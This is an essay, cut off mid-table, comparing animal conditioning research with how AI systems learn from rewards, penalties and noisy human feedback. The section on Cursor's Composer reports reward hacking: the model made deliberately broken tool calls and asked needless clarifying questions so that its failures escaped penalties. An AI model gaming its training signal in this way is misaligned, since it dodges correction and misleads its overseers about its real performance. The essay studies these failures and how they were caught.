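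Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *The click is not the trick*, compared food alone with food preceded by a click or a word in three experiments with untrained puppies. In one experiment, food alone worked better than a word followed by food for teaching a long sit. The clicker group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. The other two experiments found no differences. Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues (2020), in *What's in a Click?*, found a medium effect when they combined six studies, but those studies compared training with no training, so the result is weak evidence about the click itself. *Function matters* points out that most comparisons used simple behaviours and gave food almost at once, conditions in which a marker would add little.

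A machine also has to work out which action the feedback refers to, but this is easier for a machine because it can keep an exact record. Without a marker, programs such as Deep TAMER spread each piece of feedback over many recent decisions. If the teacher marks the right moment by tapping a key, the program can store that moment and give it all the credit, even if the feedback comes an hour later.

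Delay matters less once a behaviour is established. Costa and Boakes (2007), in *Maintenance of responding when reinforcement becomes delayed*, trained rats to press a lever for immediate reward and then introduced a delay of 20 seconds. The rats kept pressing, whereas rats that had the delay from the start never pressed much. Delay should also matter less for a trained program that spreads credit over its recent actions. If it already performs the right action 90 per cent of the time, most of a late reward will go to that action.

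Animals also strongly prefer a quick reward, even when waiting would bring them more overall, according to *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors*. In a machine, the programmer sets the strength of this preference by choosing the discount factor.

### Building a behaviour in stages

A trainer can only reinforce what an animal does, and a piglet will probably never fetch a spoon by chance. Paredes-Ramos and colleagues therefore used behavioural shaping, which rewards behaviour that comes progressively closer to the target. They divided fetching into ten stages. The piglet first had to watch the trainer for five seconds, five times in a row. Later it had to bite an object, hold it, turn 90 degrees with it, turn 180 degrees and walk back. The trainer added the word "fetch" only once the piglet could do all of this.

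The arithmetic behind shaping applies to any learner that finds actions by trial and error. If a task has ten parts and a beginner gets each one right a fifth of the time, the whole sequence succeeds by chance about once in ten million attempts. A learner that can practise and master the parts one at a time needs about five attempts to get each one right for the first time, or about 50 in all.

The trainer must also decide when to ask for more. Gilchrist and colleagues used a rule that a programmer could copy directly. Each puppy first had to sit for one second. The requirement rose by three seconds after three successes in a row and fell by three seconds after two failures in a row.

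Shaping requires a learner that can unlearn earlier lessons. A piglet that has earned food for biting a spoon must stop expecting food for biting alone. COACH suits this better than TAMER, because TAMER must first lower an estimate that earlier praise raised. Reward shaping is a different technique, despite the similar name.

### Rewards that come regardless

Thorndike found that feeding his monkeys while he held them did almost nothing to make them accept handling. Feeding a monkey only after it came near or took hold of his arm worked much better. Psychologists call this dependence of reward on behaviour *contingency*.

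In 1948, B. F. Skinner reported that some pigeons began turning in circles or tossing their heads when he fed them at fixed intervals, regardless of what they did. He argued that the food had accidentally reinforced whatever each bird was doing when the food came, and he called this "superstition".

Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) review the later evidence in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules*, and most of it goes against Skinner. He had given measurements for only one bird. When other researchers recorded pigeons' behaviour systematically, different birds did much the same things, and their behaviour resembled searching for food. Pigeons that had learned to peck a key for food often almost stopped pecking when the food came at the same intervals without their having to peck. In a study of 20 students, only three developed consistent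 superstitious behaviour.

Mice also detect when a reward no longer depends on what they do. In *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency*, researchers stopped rewarding trained mice for pressing a lever and instead delivered food at random times, every 80 seconds on average. Within eight days the mice pressed significantly less, although they still went to collect the food.

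However, some of what a pigeon does for food doesn't depend on consequences. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes an experiment in which a key lit up shortly before food arrived. The birds didn't have to peck the key to get the food, but 68 of 70 pecked it anyway. Pigeons instinctively peck at things that signal food, and a program has no such instinct unless someone programs it in.

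TAMER behaves much more like the pigeon Skinner imagined than real pigeons do. Suppose the dog's owner says "good dog" after every step to encourage it. If the dog steps right first, into the flowers, its estimate for that step rises above 0 while the estimate for going up stays at 0, so the dog will step right every time. With COACH, the effects of such praise cancel out on average, but each step the dog happens to take still becomes more likely for a while. This is a practical danger because people do praise learners to encourage them, as some of Sophie's teachers seem to have done.

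### Rewarding only some of the time

A *schedule of reinforcement* is a rule for which responses earn a reward. On a ratio schedule, the reward depends on the number of responses, such as every tenth peck. On an interval schedule, the first response after a certain time earns the reward. Both kinds of schedule can be fixed or vary around an average. Animals typically pause after each reward on fixed schedules and respond more steadily on variable ones. They respond especially fast and persistently on variable-ratio schedules.

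Charles Ferster and Skinner made these patterns famous. The 2015 edition of their *Schedules of Reinforcement* explains that the animal could respond at any time, so Skinner measured responses per unit of time. Most artificial learners have no such rate. The dog in the yard takes a step when the program triggers one, and a chatbot replies once to each message. The patterns therefore have no obvious counterpart in these systems.

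Animals that were rewarded only some of the time usually persist longer after rewards stop than animals that were rewarded every time. *Avian Emotions* describes this *partial reinforcement extinction effect* as occurring in many species and under a wide range of conditions.

Children show this effect too. In *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children*, children learned a rule for a sequence of responses. Those rewarded for every correct response got 74.9 per cent right during training, but only 51.3 per cent after the rewards stopped. Those rewarded only some of the time did worse during training, at 65.7 per cent, but better after the rewards stopped, at 58.7 per cent.

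The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the opposite. Suppose one learner gets a reward of 1 every time, so its prediction settles at 1. Another gets it half the time, so its prediction averages 0.5. With α = 0.2, each unrewarded trial then reduces the prediction by a fifth. If a learner gives up when its prediction falls below 0.1, this is what happens:

| Unrewarded trials | Always rewarded before | Rewarded half the time before |
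|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.08 (gives up) |
| 11 | 0.09 (gives up) | 0.04 |

Under the rule, the learner with partial rewards gives up first because it starts from a lower prediction. The rule has no way to detect whether the situation has changed. A single failure is startling to an animal that has always found food, while a few failures in a row are normal for one that has found food half the time.

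Bayes' rule can put numbers on this. Suppose both animals begin by thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that the rewards have stopped for good, and the first expects a reward to fail by accident once in a hundred trials. After two failures, it should be 99 per cent sure that the rewards have stopped. The second animal needs 14 failures to be equally sure.

*Affective–associative two-process theory* describes a simpler account, in which behavior during extinction depends on how many expected rewards fail to arrive. An animal that expects food half the time must respond twice as many times to miss the same number of rewards as one that always expects food. A third account, in *Avian Emotions*, relies on memory. Partially rewarded animals have often responded just after a failure and then found food, so the start of extinction feels familiar to them but is new to animals that were always rewarded.

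Adding this kind of memory to an error-correcting program could be enough to reverse its behaviour. If the state includes whether the program has just missed a reward, the partially rewarded program has learned a positive value for responding after a miss. The other program has never missed a reward, so its estimate for that state is still the initial 0. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* cites a reinforcement learner by Redish and colleagues that used the time since its last reward to tell situations apart and did show the effect.

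The partial reinforcement effect may depend on how often rewards come as well as how predictable they are. A 12-second signal followed by food half the time gives the same amount of food per second of signal as a 24-second signal always followed by food. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* describes two experiments that controlled for this rate and found no partial reinforcement effect in mice. Another team reported the effect with the rate controlled, but its two groups were already responding at different rates when the rewards stopped, which makes the result hard to interpret.

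A designer therefore can't assume that occasional praise will make a program keep repeating a behavior after the praise ends. Occasional praise has this effect if the program infers changes in its situation or keeps a record of recent rewards that affects its choices. If the program counts silence as a reward of 0, occasional praise will make it stop sooner than constant praise would. TAMER ignores silence, so silence never makes it stop, however often its teacher praised it before.

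### Paying people for what they enjoy

A reward can also make an activity less attractive to people. In 1971, the psychologist Edward Deci reported that students who had been paid to solve puzzles later spent less of their free time on them. Two years later, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett reported a study in which they promised a certificate for drawing to some nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. A week or two later, the children who had been promised one spent about 9 per cent of their free play time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for children who had received no certificate and 18 per cent for those who had received one as a surprise.

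Psychologists still disagree about how much it matters that rewards can reduce interest in a task. In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the results of about a hundred studies and concluded that rewards do little harm overall. In 1999, Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan analysed 128 experiments and found that expected, tangible rewards reduced how much people later did the task in their free time by about a third of a standard deviation, whereas praise tended to increase it. Cameron and colleagues replied in 2001 that the harm was limited to tasks people already enjoyed and to certain ways of giving rewards. Both sides accept that some rewards can reduce interest in some enjoyable tasks, but they disagree mainly about how common this is outside the laboratory.

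This effect was found in people, and the algorithms described so far would not produce it. Suppose a program receives a built-in bonus of 0.3 for drawing, and a teacher adds a reward of 1. The reward the program predicts rises towards 1.3. When the teacher stops, the prediction falls back towards 0.3, but never below. The children's interest fell below that of children who had never received a reward, so explaining the drop requires something more, such as a belief about why they were drawing.

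### What a designer can use

The best-supported rule is to mark the moment that feedback refers to. Zhu, Meger and Dudek's simulated tests support it, since asking supervisors how late they took over amounts to marking the mistake afterwards. Deep TAMER's bowling tests also support it, because the program did worse when the assumed delay before feedback was too short. Where a task allows it, the program can pause for feedback after each action.

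There is less evidence that teachers should break a task into stages. The robot's lure training had two stages, but nobody tried to teach it the same behaviour without the first. Stages can also fail if the teacher never moves on, as may have happened with the people who praised virtual dogs for any step onto the path.

Fading feedback is safe only if the learner can interpret the growing silence. Suppose right and wrong steps are equally likely, and an owner never scolds or praises a wrong step. If she praises 95 per cent of right steps, a step she doesn't praise has only a 5 per cent chance of being right. If she praises 30 per cent of them, the chance is 41 per cent. Loftin and colleagues' I-SABL algorithm can infer how often an owner praises right steps, but it assumes this rate is fixed, so an owner who gradually praises less could still mislead it.

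The simpler algorithms keep what they have learned when the teacher gives no feedback, so a teacher who has finished a lesson does better to stop giving feedback than to give weak praise.

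## What punishment does to animals, people and machines

Many psychologists once believed that punishment only temporarily suppresses a habit. They based this belief largely on experiments with rats in the 1930s and 1940s, and later work showed that the results depended a lot on how mild the punishment was.

### Slaps and shocks

In 1935, Skinner wrote that punishment weakens a response just as reward strengthens it. By 1938 he doubted this, partly because of five experiments in which a lever slapped rats' paws as they pressed it (Colombo dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto, 2019, *B. F. Skinner's evolving views of punishment*).

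In one experiment, Skinner trained two groups of four rats to press a lever for food that came every few minutes. He then withheld the food for two hours on each of two days, and for the first ten minutes one group also got a slap for every press. These rats pressed much less for a time, but they caught up, and by the end of the second day they had made about as many presses as the others. Skinner concluded that the slap had put the rats in an emotional state that interrupted their pressing. He also noted that a slap was a fairly weak punishment.

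William Estes, whose research Skinner advised, used electric shocks instead. Estes (1967) looks back on these experiments in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*. In one, rats earned food for pressing a lever, some for one hour and some for five. For the next 40 minutes, every press brought a shock and no food. Over the following four days, the rats had an hour a day with neither food nor shocks, and they began to press again. Those with one hour of training caught up with a group that had also trained for one hour but had never been shocked. Those with five hours overtook that group, but they had also had four more hours of training than it had.

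In another experiment, after ten minutes of shocks for pressing the lever, Estes put some of the rats back in their boxes for two hours with the levers removed. When the levers returned, their pressing recovered much faster than in rats that had stayed out of the boxes. Shocks given at intervals, regardless of what the rat was doing, suppressed pressing in much the same way. Much of the suppression therefore seems to have come from fear of the box and the lever, and a rat could lose that fear by sitting in the box without being shocked.

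Nathan Azrin and William Holz later suggested a different explanation, which Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023) take up in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*. Estes's shocks began when the food stopped, so the rats may have taken a shock as a sign that no food was coming, and the end of the shocks as a reason to try pressing again.

Neither explanation implies that the effects of punishment must be temporary. Estes found that stronger shocks and longer punishment suppressed behavior more, and that prolonged, severe punishment could delay recovery indefinitely.

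### What makes punishment effective

Solomon (1964) reviewed the evidence in *Punishment* and found that varying only the strength of a punishment could produce almost any result. In the range from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes, the weakest shocks merely rouse the animal or serve as a signal. Stronger shocks stop the behaviour, but it recovers completely. After still stronger shocks it recovers only in part, and after the strongest it never recovers.

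In 1966, Azrin and Holz set out the conditions under which punishment works best. It should be intense from the start and immediately follow every instance of the behaviour. The animal should be able to escape the punishment only by stopping the behaviour, and it should have another way to get what it wants.

Animals get used to punishment that starts mild and grows stronger, as Skinner's rats did. After being slapped many times, they pressed the lever as often as before, even when every press brought a slap, as long as food still came at intervals. Delay weakens punishment just as it weakens reward.

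The effect of punishment can depend more on whether the animal has another way to get the reward than on how strong the punishment is. Solomon describes an experiment by Whiting and Mowrer, who rewarded animals for taking one route to food and then punished them for it. Once the animals had stopped using that route, the researchers opened a new one that also led to food, and the animals never took the old one again. When animals have such an alternative, even very weak punishment can have lasting effects. Most of the experiments that found only temporary suppression offered no alternative, so a hungry animal had to risk the shock or go without food.

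Psychologists were less sure why an alternative helps. According to one theory, punishment works only by strengthening another behaviour that replaces the punished one, but Dunham (1971) found no direct evidence for this. Estes also rejected the theory, because animals usually stop a punished behaviour far sooner than they learn an active way to avoid a shock.

More recent experiments often give rats two levers. *Instrumental aversion coding in the basolateral amygdala* describes eight rats that could earn food from both, but every tenth press on one also brought a shock of 0.4 milliamperes. Over six sessions, the rats pressed the punished lever much less, although this pressing recovered slightly, and they pressed the safe lever more and more. The second lever is essential because, as *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* explains, a drop in pressing on a single lever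 doesn't prove that the animal has learned which act brings the punishment, since it might just be afraid of the box.

### Why some animals keep going

The same punishment can stop one animal and hardly affect another. Its effect depends partly on the reward the behaviour earns. In *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, rats under threat of shock cut back much more on working for sucrose than for cocaine. Past training also matters. *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats* found that the schedule on which rats had earned their rewards affected how they later responded to punishment.

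The effects of punishment also depend on temperament. Some rats, called sign-trackers, are drawn to a signal that announces food, while others, called goal-trackers, go straight to where the food will appear. In *Checking responses of goal- and sign-trackers are differentially affected by threat*, researchers gave both kinds shocks for wrong responses, and both began to check more often which response was right. When the shocks ended, the goal-trackers returned to their old level of checking, but the sign-trackers kept checking as they had under threat.

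A learner's first experience of punishment may also matter. *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning* found that interfering with a brain region rich in dopamine neurons while rats were first learning about punishment made them insensitive to it for a long time afterwards. When punishment fails, a teacher might therefore think it was too weak, when the learner has not worked out what it was for.

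### Side effects

Critics of punishment worry more about its side effects than about whether it works. *A Discussion of Positive Behavior Support and Applied Behavior Analysis* lists escape and avoidance, aggression, stress and anxiety among the possible side effects. Punishment can also train the punisher. If shouting ends a child's tantrum at once, this negatively reinforces the parent's shouting, and the parent will probably shout again.

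Some side effects are severe. Solomon reports that cats and dogs that get a shock while eating may stop eating, and some have starved. Yet when a shock regularly precedes food, a cat may start eating within five seconds of the shock. Punishing an animal for something it does out of fear can also prolong the behavior. Rats that had learned to run from a shock kept running longer when running was punished with another shock than when it was punished with a loud horn.

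Animals can learn when they will be punished, which lets them conceal the punished behaviour. House-training relies on the same ability, because the dog must learn that it may urinate outdoors but not indoors. A dog scolded only when its owner is watching can likewise learn to wait until she leaves. Even without an observer, the effect of punishment can depend on where the animal is. According to *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment*, animals that learned a behaviour in one setting and were punished for it in another tend to resume it when they return to the first.

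Researchers disagree about how common these effects are. *A Discussion of Positive Behavior Support and Applied Behavior Analysis* cites recent research suggesting that they are less widespread than psychologists used to think. Studies of spanking find little sign that it improves behaviour and link it to later antisocial behaviour and mental health problems, but these findings are hard to interpret because children who behave badly may also get spanked more. Clinicians who treat self-injury in children with autism or intellectual disabilities have had better results combining punishment with reinforcement than using punishment alone.

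### Where the probability goes

A program that learns from penalties has no fear that could wear off, but it does need an alternative to the penalized action, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the dog in the yard is on the tile above the start. At present it steps to the right, into the garden, with probability 0.6, which is the worst choice. It goes back down to the start with probability 0.3 and up the path, the correct choice, with probability 0.1.

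The dog chooses and learns as it did with MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH. It turns preference scores into probabilities using a rule called *softmax*. With a step size of 1, a scolding worth −1 lowers the score of the action the dog took by 1 minus that action's probability, and raises the score of every other action by that other action's probability. Praise worth +1 does the reverse.

If the dog steps into the garden and gets a scolding, the score for the garden falls by 0.4. The score for going back rises by 0.3, and the score for going up rises by only 0.1. The table shows the new probabilities and the results of some other lessons. Each lesson starts from the probabilities in the top row.

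| Lesson | Into the garden | Back to the start | Up the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| One scolding for the garden | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| One scolding for the garden, three times as strong | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| One scolding for the garden, then one for going back | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| One "good dog" for going up | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| One scolding for the garden, then one "good dog" for going up | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

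The scolding makes the dog enter the garden less often. But most of the lost probability goes to the dog's next most likely action, whether that action is right or wrong, and here it is to retreat. Solomon describes a rat that behaved similarly. It had learned to run down an alley for food, and when it was shocked there instead, it stayed in the start box.

A stronger scolding keeps the dog out of the garden more reliably, but it also makes the dog more likely to retreat and only slightly more likely to go up, which is the right step. Scolding the dog for retreating as well sends it back to the garden. Saying "good dog" once when it goes up triples the probability that it goes up, and reduces the probability that it enters the garden more than one ordinary scolding does.

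The owner can praise the dog only when it takes the right step, though, and it goes up only one time in ten. Over many attempts, the two methods raise the score for going up equally. If the owner scolds both wrong steps every time, the score rises by 0.1 nine times out of ten, an average gain of 0.09 per attempt. If she instead praises the right step and never scolds, the score rises by 0.9 one time in ten, which is also an average of 0.09. Punishment alone can therefore teach the dog the path, but only if the owner punishes *every* wrong step. If she scolds the dog for trampling the flowers but ignores it when it retreats, it will learn to retreat.

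### Training on wrong answers alone

The strongest evidence for penalties comes from Zhu and colleagues, who trained language models on 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared models that learned only from their right answers, only from penalties for their wrong ones, or from both. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a separate set of test problems.

| What the model learned from | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
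|---|---|---|
| No further training | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (PPO, a standard algorithm) | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

The model that learned only from penalties did slightly better on its first attempt than the one that learned only from rewards, and almost as well as the models that learned from both. It also kept producing varied answers. Rewarding a right answer lowers the score of every other answer, including other correct ones, so the reward-only model ended up solving fewer problems in 256 attempts than it had before training. On the harder AIME 2025 competition, the penalty-only model led over 256 attempts, but its lead over the untrained model was only two of the 30 problems.

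These results fit the arithmetic in the dog example. The penalties shifted probability to the alternatives the model was already likely to produce, and a capable model's next choice is often right. Before this training, the model already solved nearly 97 per cent of the test problems at least once in 256 attempts, so the alternatives almost always included a correct solution. Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine a model's existing knowledge rather than teach it entirely new behaviour.

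A penalty on a whole wrong solution also falls on the many parts of it that are right, such as ordinary grammar, but Zhu and colleagues' update barely lowers the scores of tokens to which the model already gives a high probability. The score of a token with probability p falls in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

The kind of mistake a model learns from also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn much more from near-misses than from random wrong answers, and describes training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. One likely reason near-misses teach more is that penalising an answer frees at most the probability the model gave it, so penalising an answer it would give once in a thousand attempts frees almost none for other answers.

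In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a program checked every answer, so the penalties were consistent and immediate and took almost no effort to give. The results therefore do not show that people could train a model by penalising its answers. A person who mistakenly gives a thumbs-down to a correct answer pushes the model towards its next most likely answer, which is probably wrong.

### Weighing good labels against bad ones

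Users who rate a chatbot's replies usually judge one reply at a time, and they seldom give equal numbers of good and bad labels. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for such data, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It is named after the two psychologists whose *prospect theory* describes how people judge gains and losses from a reference point. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, people typically felt a loss about 2.25 times as strongly as an equal gain.

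KTO first gives each reply a score, r, which is the logarithm of how much more likely the reply has become since training began. If training has doubled its probability, r is about 0.69. The reference point, z₀, measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point overall. The value of a reply is then

λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if its label is good, and

λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if its label is bad.

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and β sets how soon the curve levels off. λ_D and λ_U are the weights for good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") labels. Training changes the model to raise the total value, so a good label pushes a reply's score above the reference point and a bad label pushes it below.

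Because the curve levels off, a label has less effect as the reply moves further from the reference point. With β = 0.1, a bad label on a reply that is already 40 below the reference point has only about 7 per cent of its original force. If the reference point is still near zero, a 200-token reply gets there when each token has become about 18 per cent less likely. The levelling-off also limits the damage from wrong labels, since a reply labelled "good" has little effect if the model has learned to give it a very low probability. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line, the model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6 to 6.1.

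They recommend weighting the labels so that the good ones together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. With 100 good labels and 1,000 bad ones, each good label would count 10 to 15 times as much as a bad one. Peng and colleagues found about 17 negative messages for every positive one among chatbot users' follow-ups, so in data like that each positive message would need 17 to 25 times the weight of a negative one.

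Although the method was inspired by people's sensitivity to losses, it works best when good labels get at least as much total weight as bad ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, counting the bad labels double lowered the score on the hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5, while counting the good ones double lowered it only to 45.3. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most tests give more credit for producing good answers than for avoiding bad ones. They expect that bad labels might deserve more weight where avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing abusive language.

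The usual alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on comparisons between two replies. KTO matched or beat DPO in most tests. On school-level mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5 with KTO and 40.0 with DPO. With another model, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90 per cent of the good examples. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, also describes KTO as robust to unbalanced labels.

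However, Ethayarajh and colleagues took most of these labels from existing comparisons, not from people judging single replies. They marked the preferred reply as good and the other as bad, even though the other may have been acceptable, and they call this assumption naive. Their experiments show that a model can learn well from separate labels, but not how well it would learn from annoyed users' thumbs-downs.

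### How Composer avoided its penalties

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on real users' reactions. The company records how people react to the current version, turns those reactions into rewards, adjusts the model and checks that it hasn't become worse. If the tests go well, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor uses real reactions because it can't simulate programmers as accurately as it can simulate their computers.

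Composer found two ways to avoid penalties without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor's system discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and it was not penalized for those failures.

Softmax arithmetic shows how this could happen even though a discarded example teaches the model nothing directly. Suppose that on some hard task, Composer makes an honest attempt 90 per cent of the time and a broken call 10 per cent of the time. Every honest attempt fails and receives a penalty of one unit. The probability of a broken call rises to 12 per cent after one penalty and 53 per cent after six. Broken calls become more likely without ever being rewarded, because they are the only option that goes unpunished. Cursor fixed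 the problem by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as negative.

The second way was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward function would eventually have made asking worse than editing, so without a correction the model would have edited less and less. Jackson and colleagues noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing.

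They argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done will object. That may be true of broken tool calls, but a polite question is unlikely to annoy anyone much, and the company's own monitoring exposed the habit. More generally, penalising the visible signs of misconduct can remove those signs without stopping the misconduct.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. Training on reactions increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28 per cent, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent and cut response time by 10.3 per cent. These gains are modest, and the first two should be interpreted carefully. A model that avoided risky edits would also have more of its edits kept, so the first figure means little unless the model still attempts difficult edits.

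### Where the comparison with animals holds

A penalty does not specify what the learner should do instead, whether the learner is an animal or a program. In both cases, the behaviour that replaces the punished one depends on what else the learner tends to do and whether any of it is rewarded. Azrin and Holz's warning about escape applies exactly to Composer, whose broken tool calls let it avoid the penalty without giving up whatever had caused its failures.

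A larger penalty suppresses a program's action more, just as a stronger shock suppresses an animal's. But punishment has less effect on animals when it is introduced gradually, because they get used to it. A program doesn't get used to penalties unless its designer builds that in, so introducing them gradually need not weaken their effect.

The learners described here "fear" punishment only as a figure of speech. Estes's rats recovered from punishment by sitting in a box where nothing bad happened, but the virtual dog's scores would not change during two hours in the yard without feedback. A penalty for one action also doesn't make the dog anxious, aggressive or wary of its owner, because the penalty affects the dog only through the update to its scores.

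A penalised behaviour can still come back in a program, but for a different reason. In a neural network, the same parameters control many behaviours, so later training on something else can make a penalised action more likely again. To know whether a penalty has lasted, developers have to test for the old behaviour after each round of training.

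## Teachers who make mistakes and contradict themselves

Suppose the dog in the yard steps left from the centre garden tile, back onto the path. The teacher says "good dog" for this step on Monday and "bad dog" on Tuesday. The training record now contains a +1 and a −1 for the same action, and there are at least four possible explanations.

| Cause | What happened | What would help the dog |
|---|---|---|
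| Slip | The owner pressed the wrong button on one of the days | More feedback on the same step |
| Inconsistency | She is glad that the dog left the flowers but not that it moved away from the house, and she weighs the two differently from day to day | Treating the step as neither clearly right nor clearly wrong |
| Disagreement | Her husband, who cares only about the flowers, was teaching on Monday | Knowing who gave each signal |
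| Changed standard | On Monday the dog usually trampled the garden, but by Tuesday it usually didn't, so she expected more | Giving recent feedback more weight |

A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. Averaging many signals removes occasional mistakes, but if the owner and her husband want different things, training on the average may produce a dog that suits neither of them. If she has raised her standards, the average mixes her new standards with her old ones.

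A teacher who rates the same action differently at different times may have changed standards rather than made a mistake. The online workers in MacGlashan and colleagues' study rated the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved before. In a study reported in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people's preferences also depended on what they believed a program could do, and simple interventions could change those beliefs.

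### What random mistakes cost

Slips are the easiest of the four to analyse. They are *teacher error*, meaning random mistakes that average out over many signals. Suppose an action deserves +1 and the teacher flips a fraction e of her labels at random. The average label is then

(1 − e) × 1 + e × (−1) = 1 − 2e.

The average still points in the right direction as long as the error rate e is below one half, but the signal is weaker. Random scatter in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so a signal half as strong takes four times as many labels to detect. If the scatter of the individual labels stays about the same, the learner needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would from an error-free teacher.

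| Labels flipped | Average signal | Labels needed, compared with a perfect teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

A majority vote on a single step also needs many more labels as the error rate rises. To be right 95 per cent of the time, it needs seven labels when 20 per cent are wrong and about 65 when 40 per cent are wrong.

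Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, flipped some of the feedback labels given to Deep COACH, the neural-network version of MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm. It slowly learned to balance a pole on a moving cart even with 40 per cent of the labels wrong, when feedback was unlimited. When the number of labels was limited, it performed much worse and even lost skills it had already learned.

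A more careful teacher can therefore be better than a more talkative one. According to the formula, raising a teacher's accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent helps as much as getting 78 per cent more feedback. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) describes simulated trainers whose advice was right 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Results improved when the advice was more reliable, but not necessarily when it was more frequent.

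### When approval and rejection are not equally reliable

A teacher who wants to encourage the learner may approve many bad steps and reject hardly any good ones. Let y be 1 when she approves and 0 when she rejects. Let e₀ be the chance that she approves bad behaviour and e₁ the chance that she rejects good behaviour. If r is the correct verdict (1 for good, 0 for bad), the average label is

e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁)r.

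For bad behaviour this gives e₀, and for good behaviour 1 − e₁, as it should. Solving for r shows how to correct each label:

corrected label = (y − e₀)/(1 − e₀ − e₁).

If a teacher approves bad behaviour 30% of the time (e₀ = 0.3) and rejects good behaviour 10% of the time (e₁ = 0.1), an approval counts as 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, and a rejection counts as −0.5. Good behaviour then averages 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and bad behaviour averages 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.

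Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, used this correction to train a program that operates a desktop computer by clicking and typing. The teacher was a model that looked at the final screenshot and judged whether the program had completed its task. The researchers estimated the teacher's two error rates separately for macOS, Windows and Linux, using tasks they had set aside and labelled with the true outcome. With corrected rewards and a separate program for each system, success rates rose from 8.4 to 20.3 per cent on the macOS test, 33.1 to 44.2 on the Windows test and 28.3 to 43.2 on the Linux test. These final rates were on average 5.1 percentage points higher than those from training on the raw verdicts.

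Sumyk and Kosovan consider false approvals more harmful than false rejections. A false approval reinforces a failure, while a false rejection mainly slows learning by making rewards rarer.

The size of the correction's benefit is a little surprising. If the same two error rates apply to everything the program does, the raw verdicts already give the right behaviour a higher reward on average, and the correction only shifts and stretches the scale. It should matter more when the rates differ between tasks or when the learner also receives another reward. Some of the benefit may have come from the new scale's effect on training, since a failure now receives a penalty instead of a reward of 0.

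The main difficulty is measuring e₀ and e₁. This requires examples whose true quality the designer can check without the teacher, but a human teacher is most useful where no such check exists. The rates can also change during training. A program that learns from approvals may drift towards the failures that look most like successes in a screenshot, which would raise e₀ after the designer has measured it. Finally, when the teacher is barely better than chance, the formula divides by a small number. If both error rates are 40 per cent, an approval counts as 3 and a rejection as −2, so a few unlucky labels can have a large effect.

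### Five scripted teachers

Researchers often test how well a learner copes with imperfect teachers by writing programs that imitate them. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced five such programs for methods that learn from comparisons. A perfect teacher would use the task's programmed reward to pick the better of two clips. Each program has access to this reward but differs from the perfect teacher in one way. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapted the programs to ratings of single clips. Its perfect teacher scores a clip from 0 to 1 and labels it good if the score is above 0.5.

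| Teacher | Comparing two clips | Rating one clip |
|---|---|---|
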